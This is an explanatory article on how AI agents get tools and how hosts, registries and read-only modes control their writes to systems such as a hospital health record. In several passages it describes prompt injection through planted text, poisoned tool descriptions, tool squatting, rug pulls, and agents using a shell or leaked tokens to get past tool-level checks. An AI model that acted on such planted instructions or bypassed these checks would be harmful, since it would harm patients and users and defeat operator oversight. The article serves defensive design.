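# Tool registration and write-access controls for AI agents in high-stakes systems

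## How an agent gets its tools

The language model in an AI agent only takes in and produces text, so it needs tools to do things like open a file or send a payment. A tool is a function the model can call, with a name, a description and an input schema (a specification of the inputs it accepts). The model's calls go to the host, which is the application that runs the model, offers it tools, and forwards or refuses each call. Tool registration is the step in which developers or administrators add a function to the set an agent can run. Write-access controls are the checks that determine when a tool may change something outside the conversation, such as a patient's chart or a bank ledger.

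A hospital might give its doctors an AI assistant with four tools. `get_patient` looks up a patient, `get_allergies` fetches the allergies on file, `draft_note` prepares a clinical note for a doctor to finish, and `create_medication_order` orders a drug. All four connect to the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores patients' charts and lets clinicians place orders. They use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard data format and web interface for reading and writing health records. The EHR is the system of record here, meaning the system whose data a write changes. A doctor may notice and ignore a wrong dose in the assistant's chat window, but a pharmacist may dispense a wrong dose recorded in the EHR.

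### One call, step by step

Suppose a doctor types an instruction to start a patient on amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day. The host sends the model that message together with a definition of each tool on offer. The definition of the ordering tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_medication_order",
  "description": "Place a medication order in a patient's chart.",
  "inputSchema": {
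    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": { "type": "string" },
      "drug": { "type": "string" },
      "dose_mg": { "type": "number" },
      "times_per_day": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["patient_id", "drug", "dose_mg", "times_per_day"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that a piece of data must contain and the values each may take. The model receives the whole definition as text. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide to its tool interface, the definitions go into the system message, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation. They count toward the limit on how much text the model can take in, and OpenAI charges for them as input.

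The model then returns a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Its first request will probably be for `get_patient`, because it needs the patient's identifier. The host reads the request, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. Then it runs the model again on the longer conversation. This time the model may return a request for `get_allergies`, and on the next run one for `create_medication_order` with the identifier, drug and dose filled in. When the model returns text with no request, the loop ends and the doctor reads the reply. In this example, one instruction takes four runs of the model and three tool calls.

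An interpreter, not the model, runs the functions an agent calls. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, where the interpreter is an ordinary deterministic program on the application's side that reads the model's output and contacts the server that holds the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division for the company's Claude models, though the code for some tools runs on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's. Every control over an agent's writes depends on this arrangement, because a programmer can make the code between the model's output and the patient's chart block a write.

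Checking arguments against the schema is a weak safeguard. It rejects an order whose dose is the word "lots", but accepts an order for 5,000 mg or for the wrong patient, since both have the right format. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments reliably follow the schema, and recommends leaving it on, but this also controls only the format. The model may well call `get_allergies` before it orders a penicillin, but nothing in the loop requires it to. If it doesn't, the order goes ahead unless another part of the system stops it.

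Good tool design prevents some of these errors. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, if a customer has already selected an order, the refund tool should not take an order number from the model, because the code can supply it. Similarly, if the hospital's host knows which chart the doctor has open, it can drop `patient_id` from the schema and fill it in itself, so the model can't pick the wrong patient.

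### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, the developers of each host would have to write their own connection to every outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common open standard for connecting hosts to servers that supply tools. When the MCP project released the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

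MCP splits the work among three kinds of program. A server supplies tools and runs them. The host runs the model and manages the conversation. Inside the host, a separate client maintains the connection to each server. The protocol's official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor that acts as a host and creates one client for a remote error-tracking server and another for a server that reads files on the same machine. The hospital's assistant would have a client for the EHR's server, and perhaps a second for a server that holds the list of drugs the pharmacy stocks.

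The host and the server share responsibility for safety. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policies and consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the information it needs. This protects privacy but limits what the server can check. For example, a call to `create_medication_order` gives the EHR's server the patient, drug and dose but not what the doctor said, so the server cannot check whether the doctor asked for the order. The host has the conversation but may not have the hospital's prescribing rules.

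A client learns what tools a server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, description and input schema, and sometimes annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that are not guaranteed to be accurate. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, which it uses to tell the model what tools are available. Names can clash in the registry because a tool's name need only be unique within its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, recommends that the client distinguish between tools with the same name, such as two named `search`, for instance by adding a prefix for each server. The client should not build the prefix from the name a server reports for itself, since two servers may report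 the same one.

A server may limit its tool list to what the caller's credentials permit, so a nurse without prescribing rights might get a list with no `create_medication_order` on it. The server must not vary the list between connections or change it as a side effect of other requests. This restriction is new. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed the protocol's own sessions and the opening handshake between client and server, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. The doctor's conversation with the assistant still has a beginning and an end, but the server cannot rely on having received any of it.

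The list can also change during the conversation. If the hospital's IT staff withdraw `create_medication_order`, the server notifies any client that has subscribed to such changes. The client then requests the list again, and the host updates the model's menu. The same process can add a new tool or a new version of an old one. But notices are optional and may not arrive, so the Model Context Protocol overview advises clients to also request the list at intervals. Clients may also store a list for as long as the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A host can therefore keep showing the model a tool that the hospital has withdrawn. During that time, the server keeps the order out of the chart by refusing to run the tool.

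A refused or failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. A request that is malformed or names a nonexistent tool produces a protocol error, which the host may or may not pass to the model. An error inside the tool, such as a past date where the function needs a future one, comes back as a tool result marked as an error. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so it can correct the arguments and try again.

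### Function calling and agent kits

A developer can give an agent tools without MCP. With OpenAI's function calling, the application lists its tools in each request to the model and contains the code that runs them. The loop is otherwise the same as the one described above. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions, because accuracy is higher when the initial set is small. For larger collections, it provides a search tool that lets the model find deferred definitions and load them into the conversation as needed. Agent software development kits (SDKs) package the whole loop, along with permission settings, so the developer doesn't have to write the interpreter. Hosts often combine these approaches. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a host-side program that puts local functions and tools from MCP servers in the same registry and decides permissions the same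 way for both.

### From registration to authorisation

A tool goes through four steps before it changes a record, and people often run them together.

Registration adds a tool to the set the host can run. At the hospital, IT staff do this when they connect the EHR's server. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) compare tools to system calls, the requests an ordinary program makes to have the operating system act for it. They note that tools differ in one respect, because agents may discover them, and suppliers may update or revoke them, while the system is running. Their conceptual proposal therefore includes a privileged admission step that classifies each new tool before an agent can use it.

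Exposure shows a registered tool to the model in a given session, so that the model can ask for it. The host might expose all four tools when a doctor logs in, and only `get_patient` when a billing clerk does. This shortens the menu and cuts down on mistakes, but it does not lock anything. A host finds the function to run by looking up the name in the model's output. If that lookup covers every registered tool, a request that names a hidden one will succeed, and the model may have picked up the name from an earlier message or a document. Jin and colleagues let a host trim the list that the model sees, but they leave the refusing to a separate permission engine. (They use "registration" for both adding a tool and making it visible.)

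The model then makes a request, which is a proposal with no authority of its own. One reason to treat it this way is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text the agent reads for an instruction. A sentence planted in a referral letter could lead the assistant to request an opioid order that no doctor wanted.

Authorisation is the decision whether to run a particular request, given its arguments and the user it is for. In Agentao, the host can allow the call, deny it, or ask a person to confirm it. The decision can differ between two calls to the same tool. For example, a hospital might allow the assistant to order 500 mg of amoxicillin but not 5,000 mg.

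The setting `allowed_tools` has different effects in OpenAI's interface and Anthropic's Agent SDK. In OpenAI's interface, it restricts the model to calling a subset of the tools whose definitions it has received. According to Anthropic's documentation, the SDK's version approves the listed tools in advance and leaves all the others available. A developer who moves from OpenAI's interface to the SDK might list only `get_patient` and `get_allergies` to keep the agent from placing orders, but this only approves those two read tools in advance. Whether an order can still go through depends on the SDK's other permission settings. To block a tool in the SDK, the developer has to list it in `disallowed_tools`.

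### Ideas from access control

Deciding which program may do what to which data is a much older problem than language models, and its basic terms still apply. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. The doctor is a principal in the EHR. The hospital has to choose whether the assistant is another principal or acts under the doctor's name, and this choice determines whose name is recorded on an order. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a chart does not include permission to write in it.

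*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, sets out eight design principles, three of which bear directly on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. An assistant that only summarises charts does not need `create_medication_order`. Hiding the tool from the model does not satisfy the principle if the host still logs in to the EHR with an account that can place orders.

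Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If a doctor's prescribing rights end at noon, a check made that morning should not allow the doctor to prescribe through the assistant at one o'clock. For agents, complete mediation requires an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that every call must pass through and that can refuse the call. Checking every access is difficult. Anthropic's documentation describes a rule that blocks writes to a folder by the agent's file tools and by the shell commands that it recognises. A script that the agent runs can still write to files in that folder, so Anthropic points developers to enforcement by the operating system.

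Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a stated condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should have access, and who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that lists prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed in normal use. If a system cannot run a check at all, for instance because the server that holds the prescribing rules is down, it "fails closed" if it refuses the action and "fails open" if it proceeds.

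Current agent software follows this principle unevenly. In its default mode, Anthropic's SDK denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, the developer's code or a person approves it. Another mode skips the prompts and approves calls to unlisted tools, with some exceptions. Agentao refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, and Jin and colleagues describe its procedure as conservative. But the procedure's last step allows any call to a known tool that matches no rule, unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation. If the hospital's staff had registered `create_medication_order` without that mark and written no rule that covers it, the order would go through outside read-only mode.

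## What registration controls and what it leaves open

The simplest way to keep an agent from ordering drugs is to give it no tool that orders them. If the hospital's staff connect only `get_patient` and `get_allergies`, neither a doctor's request nor a sentence planted in a referral letter should be able to add an order to the chart. The argument that this amounts to access control has three premises:

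1. The agent acts only through tool calls.
2. The host runs only registered tools.
3. Each registered tool does no more than its definition describes.

If all three conditions hold and none of the registered tools can write, the agent cannot write. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Even if a prompt injection fooled the model completely, the agent could not change the chart.

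*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) makes a similar argument, treating the tools a model can see as temporary authority. Its experiments used a simulated registry of 100 calendar, email and file tools, and a scripted agent that obeyed any planted instruction if the tool it required was available. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were available, and none succeeded when the system withheld risky tools until a trusted step had authorised them. Seven commercial and open models gave the same result. A filter that chose tools only by their usefulness to the task let 25% of attacks through.

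The zeros follow from the set-up, because the simulation cannot run a tool that it does not offer. Iyer and Suresh Babu state that their method assumes the host treats the list as the complete set of callable tools, so that a request naming any other tool fails. They also list problems the method does not prevent, including bad arguments to an allowed tool and harm from a mislabelled tool.

### Where the premises fail

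A general-purpose tool's definition can be accurate without showing which specific actions the tool allows. A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes, so its definition covers almost everything. A tool that runs raw SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can change a row as easily as read one if the database account has write permission. A browser tool can click through the ordering screen of the electronic health record (EHR) under the doctor's login. If a hospital registered any of these tools, an agent might be able to place orders even though no tool on the hospital's list had "order" in its name.

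*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) examines how far removing tools would restrict one commercial coding agent. The agent listed its own 143 tools and sorted their effects into ten classes, such as writing a file or contacting a person. If an administrator kept the shell but removed every other tool with a given effect, five of the ten effects would still be possible through the shell: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets from the environment. The other five, which included publishing and changing an external service, needed a credential that the shell did not have. Removing only the shell would have blocked one class, because another tool could produce each of the other nine effects. The inventory covers one session and relies on the agent's reading of tool descriptions, so the exact split may not apply to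 other agents.

Those missing credentials matter for the premise that the agent acts only through tool calls. The premise is literally true, but the argument also requires every route to the record to go through a tool intended for it. Suppose a configuration file on the assistant's machine contains an access token for the EHR. An agent with a shell can read the token and send the EHR an order directly, bypassing `create_medication_order` and all its checks. In the talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Morrow (2026), the lead developer of GitHub's MCP server, reports that many MCP users kept plaintext tokens where their agents could reach them. The tokens were often long-lived and carried more permissions than the work required.

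A host can run only registered tools while nobody controls what gets registered. If it automatically merges each new tool list from its servers, it will register whatever the suppliers add. If the EHR's vendor adds an ordering tool to a server that the hospital connected for reading, the agent gains write access without anyone at the hospital deciding to grant it. How easily this happens depends on the host. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 survey of programs that run agents, found that the most common design was a registry to which developers add tools explicitly in code (34.3%). Another 14.3% discovered their tools through MCP.

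A reviewer can also miss tools that are already available. In Takashita's inventory, the agent started the session with 43 visible tools and could load the other 100 by running a search. Those 100 added no new class of effect, but only because the first 43 already covered all ten classes.

Sub-agents raise the same problem. An assistant with no write tool may have a tool that starts a helper agent with write tools of its own, so the hospital has to count the helper's tools as part of what the assistant can do. In Agentao, Jin and colleagues register sub-agents as ordinary tools, and the read-only mode denies every tool not marked read-only. This stops the assistant from starting a helper that can write, if whoever marks the helper has checked the helper's own tools.

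### Capabilities, lists, hidden tools and prompts

Registration resembles a capability system, an old approach to security in which a program gets permission by holding an unforgeable object, such as a reference to a file, regardless of the program's identity. A program without the reference cannot request access to the file. This approach addresses the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it holds for another purpose.

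An unregistered tool is like a capability that the agent does not hold, except that a tool's name is ordinary text that anyone can produce, so the host has to enforce the restriction. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that works more like capabilities because it uses signed tokens. When the system approves a call, it issues a token for a particular action and resource, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Unlike a pure capability, the token also names the agent and session that may use it.

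The tokens also limit sub-agents. Suppose a parent's token permits action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations. A token that the parent passes to a helper must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

Authority can only shrink as agents delegate it down a chain, and the chain has to end. For example, a parent agent that can only read charts cannot give a child agent permission to write in them.

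Whereas registration limits the agent's tools, an access-control list is attached to the record and names the people or programs that may read or change it. Lists make it easy to see who can write in a chart and to withdraw that right, and the EHR already has them. However, they grant access by identity, so if the assistant logs in as the doctor, the EHR will accept any order the doctor could place, including one that came from a planted sentence. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, argue that authorization should depend on what the current request justifies, while fixed permissions cover everything an integration may ever do. An agent may have permission to export records for some jobs, but a user who asks for a summary has given it no reason to export anything. Leaving the export tool out of the agent's set prevents exports through that tool. The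 access-control list is still useful if the agent uses a shell or a stray token, because the EHR will refuse a write from an account without write permission.

Hiding a tool is weaker than leaving it unregistered, since a hidden tool may still be callable. Zhu and Wang's gateway therefore removes unneeded tools from the list for each request and also rejects any call that names one of them. GitHub's MCP server relies on the access token's permissions to block unauthorized writes, whichever type of token is used. It hides tools that an older-style token lacks permissions for, but shows every tool to holders of newer fine-grained tokens and relies on the interface behind the server to reject calls the token doesn't permit (GitHub, 2026).

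Instructing the model not to write is an even weaker control. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested four models, and three of them attempted a forbidden call in nearly every trial when their context contained a forged record. A check outside the model blocked every unauthorised call.

### Who may register a tool

At the hospital, IT staff decide which tools to add, but anyone can publish a server in the public MCP registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 21,643 servers in a copy of the registry made in August 2026. A user who installs one of these servers typically runs a stranger's code with the user's own credentials and file access.

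*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines "tool squatting" as the deceptive registration or representation of a tool, by analogy with registering misleading web domains. In one of its examples, a rogue administrator registers a server called "SecureCodeAnalyzerV2" that imitates an official code scanner. The administrator gives it access to all the company's code, and it inserts backdoors into the programs it scans.

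In the other example, an insider edits the description of a genuine tool that gathers sales data, but not its code. The new description says the tool also sends a copy to a backup service, which the attacker controls. An agent that reads this may take the backup for a normal step and use another tool to send the data there itself. A poisoned description on a harmless tool can lead the model to misuse a powerful one, so a hospital with an ordering tool also has to care about how its read tools are described.

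A human reviewer may miss malicious instructions in a tool description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes attackers who hide them with invisible characters or in text that the user interface does not display. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises results from MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The 20 agent set-ups generally failed to resist these attacks, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. One plausible reason is that models that are better at following instructions are also more likely to follow planted ones.

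Successful attacks in a benchmark do not show that attackers are common. Kraishan scanned source code for 14,353 of the registry's servers and found no overt description poisoning. The scanner looks for known patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. The result suggests that crude attacks on public servers are rare, but the scan did not cover insiders who edit descriptions on private servers.

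Narajala and colleagues propose a registry in which only administrators can add tools, and only after a security review. Administrators also register the agents, each of which receives an identity and a credential for connecting to the registry. An agent's search returns only the tools its policies permit. The agent must request access before using a tool, and the registry then checks the agent's identity, its list of allowed tools and any conditions, such as working hours or a daily limit. The registry also checks the tool's trust score, which in the paper's example runs from 0 to 100 and reflects outdated versions and known vulnerabilities in the software the tool depends on. If every check passes, the agent gets a short-lived credential for that tool, and the registry logs the request.

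For the hospital, this would stop a ward from connecting an unknown server on its own. However, the design has not been tested empirically, and the paper leaves the formula for the trust score to future work. It also assumes a trusted administrator, although a rogue administrator carries out one of the two attacks it describes. Two-person review, which the paper mentions as an option, would make that attack harder. Another weakness is that the registry gives the temporary credential to the agent. A planted instruction could lead the agent to misuse or leak it, though the credential's narrow scope and short life would limit the damage.

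### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful review at registration covers only the tool as it was that day, and the tool can change later. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a supplier offers a harmless tool, waits for people to trust it and then makes it malicious. Most changes are harmless, but a host may have no way to distinguish them from malicious ones.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Silent changes include any rewritten description, even a corrected typo. The 370 servers that kept their name but moved their address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of those were routine migrations,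 but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a lower rate of change from a study by Bharti, who tracked 19,099 servers for about 89 days and found that descriptions changed on only 8.6% of them. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. The two studies are compatible, because Kraishan covered nearly a year and left out servers with a single version. Kraishan's count of servers with changed descriptions is about 15% of the whole registry. Neither study could track changes to the tools themselves, because the registry does not store tool definitions.

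In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) installed 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and retrieved each release's tool list. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between successive releases. An ordinary compatibility check would pass 580 of these changes, because every call that worked before still worked. But 412 of the 580 let the agent supply a value it could not supply before, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs.

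Desktop Commander, for example, is a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Between two releases, its `execute_command` tool gained an argument called `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. A rule written to block dangerous commands in one shell may not recognise them in another. A new argument can also turn a read tool into a write tool. If a new version of `get_patient` accepted an address to send the results to, the hospital's assistant could send out patient data even though nobody had registered a tool for sending.

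Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanning tools and found none that requires new approval when a tool's schema widens, although they could not determine how two of them behave. One of the eight offers an optional check that flags any change.

The obvious remedy is pinning, which ties an approval to an exact version or definition and requires a new approval when it changes. The drawback is the number of re-approval requests. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, pinning each tool's whole definition would have produced 2,004, and pinning only the input schema 1,197. They propose requiring re-approval only when the new schema permits something the old one did not, which would have reduced the number to 645. But this rule ignores descriptions, so a newly poisoned description would not trigger a request. A hospital with a few servers can probably review every change,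 but a developer with dozens may start to approve requests without reading them. Ameur and colleagues worry that even 645 requests would encourage this.

None of these rules detects a change in a tool's behavior if its definition stays the same. Pinning a software package helps if the hospital runs the package itself, but a remote server runs on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can change the code at any time. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends a tool test inputs and compares the answers with earlier ones. Its monitoring found seven tools whose answers had drifted while the servers' version numbers stayed the same. In a simulated rug pull, the check cut the share of calls that returned corrupted values from 6.3% to 1.7%, but it also refused some calls. The method suits read tools better than write tools, because testing `create_medication_order` would require a dummy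 patient or a separate copy of the EHR.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, a 2026 study of registry changes over 89 days, recommends tying approval to a tool's content and rechecking the whole collection at intervals. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would miss too many changes in the others.

### Registries and read-only modes in use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to route each tool call through the registry. Its *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* warns that if a registry exists only as a document, agents can still call unapproved tools. Each entry should record the approved version, the permissions the tool needs and the date its review expires, and automated jobs should remove tools that are past that date. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* ranks organisations on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, agents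 have blanket access and decide for themselves how to use it. At the second, a shared list of tools exists but depends on reviewers' discipline. Default-deny rules that are enforced outside the model on every call appear only at the fourth level.

AWS's gateway gives agents a single point of access to their tools and could serve as a registry, but AWS acknowledges that any agent that can reach the gateway can call a tool as soon as an administrator adds it. To control which agent may use which tool, the customer has to add either a separate policy that denies calls by default or custom access code.

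Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a rule that administrators can apply to a project, a folder or a whole organisation. It refuses any call that meets this condition:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The expression checks whether the tool has a read-only label. The first `false` is the default when there is no label, so the rule refuses unlabelled tools as well as those marked as writing. This fail-safe default also covers tools that a supplier adds later. It does not protect against a write tool falsely labelled read-only.

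GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes write tools. In a test reported in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), an engineer started the server in this mode and called `create_repository` by name. The server replied that the tool was unknown, so the mode does more than hide write tools from the model. The source code shows that the filter keeps only tools whose definitions carry a read-only label, and GitHub writes those labels. Users therefore have to trust GitHub, rather than an unknown supplier, to label the tools correctly.

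Morrow reports that roughly 17% of users turned this mode on. Some of the rest presumably left it off because they wanted their agents to write. But Morrow also found that most users never changed the default settings, even when this took only a small edit to a configuration file, so defaults determine much of what agents can do. MongoDB's MCP server also allows writes unless the user turns on its read-only mode. MongoDB advises customers to turn on that mode and to connect through a read-only database account, so that the database will reject any write the server lets through.

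## What makes a tool a write tool

GitHub's read-only mode and Google Cloud's deny rule both rely on a label that someone attached to each tool, so what they block depends on what that person counted as a write. The safest definition of a write tool is any tool that can change state outside the conversation, for example by editing or deleting data, sending a message, placing an order or making a payment. A tool's name and the type of request it sends are not enough to tell whether it is a write tool.

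A raw SQL tool is a write tool because it can change data, even if most calls to it are harmless lookups. Checking how each command begins does not reliably identify the lookups. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command starting with `SELECT`, the usual word for a lookup, may still call a function with other effects. In their own review, an AI system suggested that a tool for searching a web page had no effect, but it had missed an option that saves the output to a file.

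Waghmare and Sufi propose declaring a boundary for each tool and counting only the changes inside it. Without one, the definition would make almost every tool a write tool, because most lookups leave a trace. The EHR, for instance, logs who opened which chart. A hospital could reasonably leave this access log outside the boundary, since the log exists only to record that the lookup took place.

### Five properties in one word

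The term "write" covers at least five distinct properties. Let *s* be the state of a record and *f*(*s*) its state after a call with fixed arguments.

- The call changes state if *f*(*s*) ≠ *s* for some *s*.
- It destroys something if it removes or overwrites information.
- It is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*, so that a repeat has no further effect.
- It is undoable if the caller can make another call that brings back *s*.
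- It reaches outside parties if people or systems beyond the record's owner receive something.

Deleting a note is idempotent, because a second call finds nothing left to delete, but it is irreversible without a backup. Adding one to a count of doses given destroys nothing and can be undone by subtracting one, but it is not idempotent, because two calls add two. If a tool is known to be idempotent, the host can repeat a call whose reply went missing without causing further harm, but idempotence does not limit the harm the first call can do.

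| Call | Changes state | Destroys | Idempotent | Undoable | Reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up allergies | No | No | Yes | Nothing to undo | No |
| Add one to a dose count | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delete a note that has no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Set a patient's status to "discharged" | Yes | Yes, the old status | Yes | If the system kept the old status | No |
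| Email a patient | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Idempotence makes a write harder to undo. If *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), then the starting states *s* and *f*(*s*) both lead to *f*(*s*), so the result doesn't show which came before. A chart that reads "discharged" after the call may or may not have read "discharged" before it. An idempotent write can therefore be undone only if someone kept a record of the earlier state. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, gives setting a status field as an example of an idempotent but irreversible operation, and posting a deletable comment as one that is reversible but not idempotent. The status example holds only where the system keeps no history.

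*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) also argues that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can capture these differences. It adds two properties that matter when several agents work at once or a call runs twice. Operations commute if their order makes no difference, and an operation is deterministic if the same call always produces the same effect. Two agents can each add one to a count in either order, but if one deletes a note and the other adds a line to it, the order matters. Commuting is a property of a pair of operations, so a label on one tool can't fully describe it.

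Whether a call can be undone also depends on who made it and who has seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the caller already has the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen the changed state or acted on it. An audit log might satisfy only the first condition. Deleting a sent email from the sender's mailbox doesn't meet the third, because the patient may have read it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes sending email as destructive for this reason, even though it only adds a message to the sender's mailbox.

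### Hard cases

A tool that lets the model choose any web address is a write tool, because the address can carry data to whoever runs the site. For example, a sentence planted in a referral letter could tell the hospital's assistant to open a web page whose address ends with the patient's name and diagnosis. The request would deliver the diagnosis to the site's operator, and the site's log may keep it. Web conventions nevertheless class this request as a read, and the test gateway in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counts `GET` requests, the standard way to fetch a page, as reads. The definition can exclude the hospital's own access log because the hospital, unlike a stranger who runs a website, is already entitled to the data in it.

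Several recent systems give web requests special treatment for this reason. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, chat, banking and travel data. It classes 44 tools as local reads, 24 as writes or outward actions, and one, the tool that fetches web pages, as an "external read". It checks calls to the external read but not to the local reads. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested eight models with planted instructions to fetch an attacker's web address. Undefended agents complied in 85 of 168 attempts. With CapLite, which refuses to fetch any address not stated in the user's request, none of the 168 attempts succeeded.

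Waghmare and Sufi measured the effects of this caution by replaying recorded agent runs. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Pausing for approval at every ordinary write would have caught 18 of them. Also pausing at web requests once the agent had read any data would have caught all 29, with only nine extra pauses across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). The runs came from a single older model, and 29 attacks is a small sample, but the broader rule seems to add few pauses.

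Saving a draft note is a write if the draft goes anywhere other people can find it. If `draft_note` only returns text to the chat window, nothing outside the conversation changes. But if it saves the text in the EHR, other staff may open it, and it may overwrite a draft the doctor had started. A saved draft is still a much smaller write than a signed note. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, uses this difference by turning write requests into drafts for review unless someone has switched on automatic execution for a limited time.

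Marking a message as read can cause harm, even though it is idempotent and one click reverses it. A doctor may use the unread marks as a to-do list, in which case a marked laboratory result could go unseen for days. None of the five properties measures how serious a mistake would be, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility in place of severity, since people can come to harm before anyone reverses the action. A write tool can also have a name that suggests it only reads, such as a `get_message` tool that marks each message as read when it opens it.

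An order that stays pending until a doctor signs it is also a write, because it adds an entry to the record and a task to the doctor's queue. It reaches the pharmacy only after the signature, so a wrong dose at this stage only takes up some of the doctor's attention. This protection is lost if the host also offers a `sign_order` tool, because the assistant can then create an order with one call and sign it with another. The hospital therefore has to classify the two tools together.

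### MCP's four hints

MCP lets a server describe a tool's effects with four optional annotations, each true or false:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive rather than purely additive? | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | False |
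| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open set of outside entities? | True |

By default, a client should treat a tool with no annotations as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with external systems. There is no annotation for whether a tool's effects can be undone.

People disagreed from the start about how useful such labels are. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, tells clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

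The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. They are already the most cautious values, so a hint adds something only if it relaxes a precaution, as "read-only" and "not destructive" do. A malicious supplier would make those same claims, so a client that applies the defaults gains no safety from an untrusted server's hints. In practice, many clients do not apply the defaults strictly, and for those clients an honest "destructive" label may prompt a useful warning.

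The protocol's maintainers now distinguish hints, which inform decisions and remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which a system enforces. They argue that if a safeguard works only when the annotation is true, it belongs in the authorisation layer or the software that runs the tool. Google Cloud's deny rule falls between the two because it enforces a label that may be false. The read-only database account that MongoDB recommends is a contract because it blocks writes however the tool is labelled.

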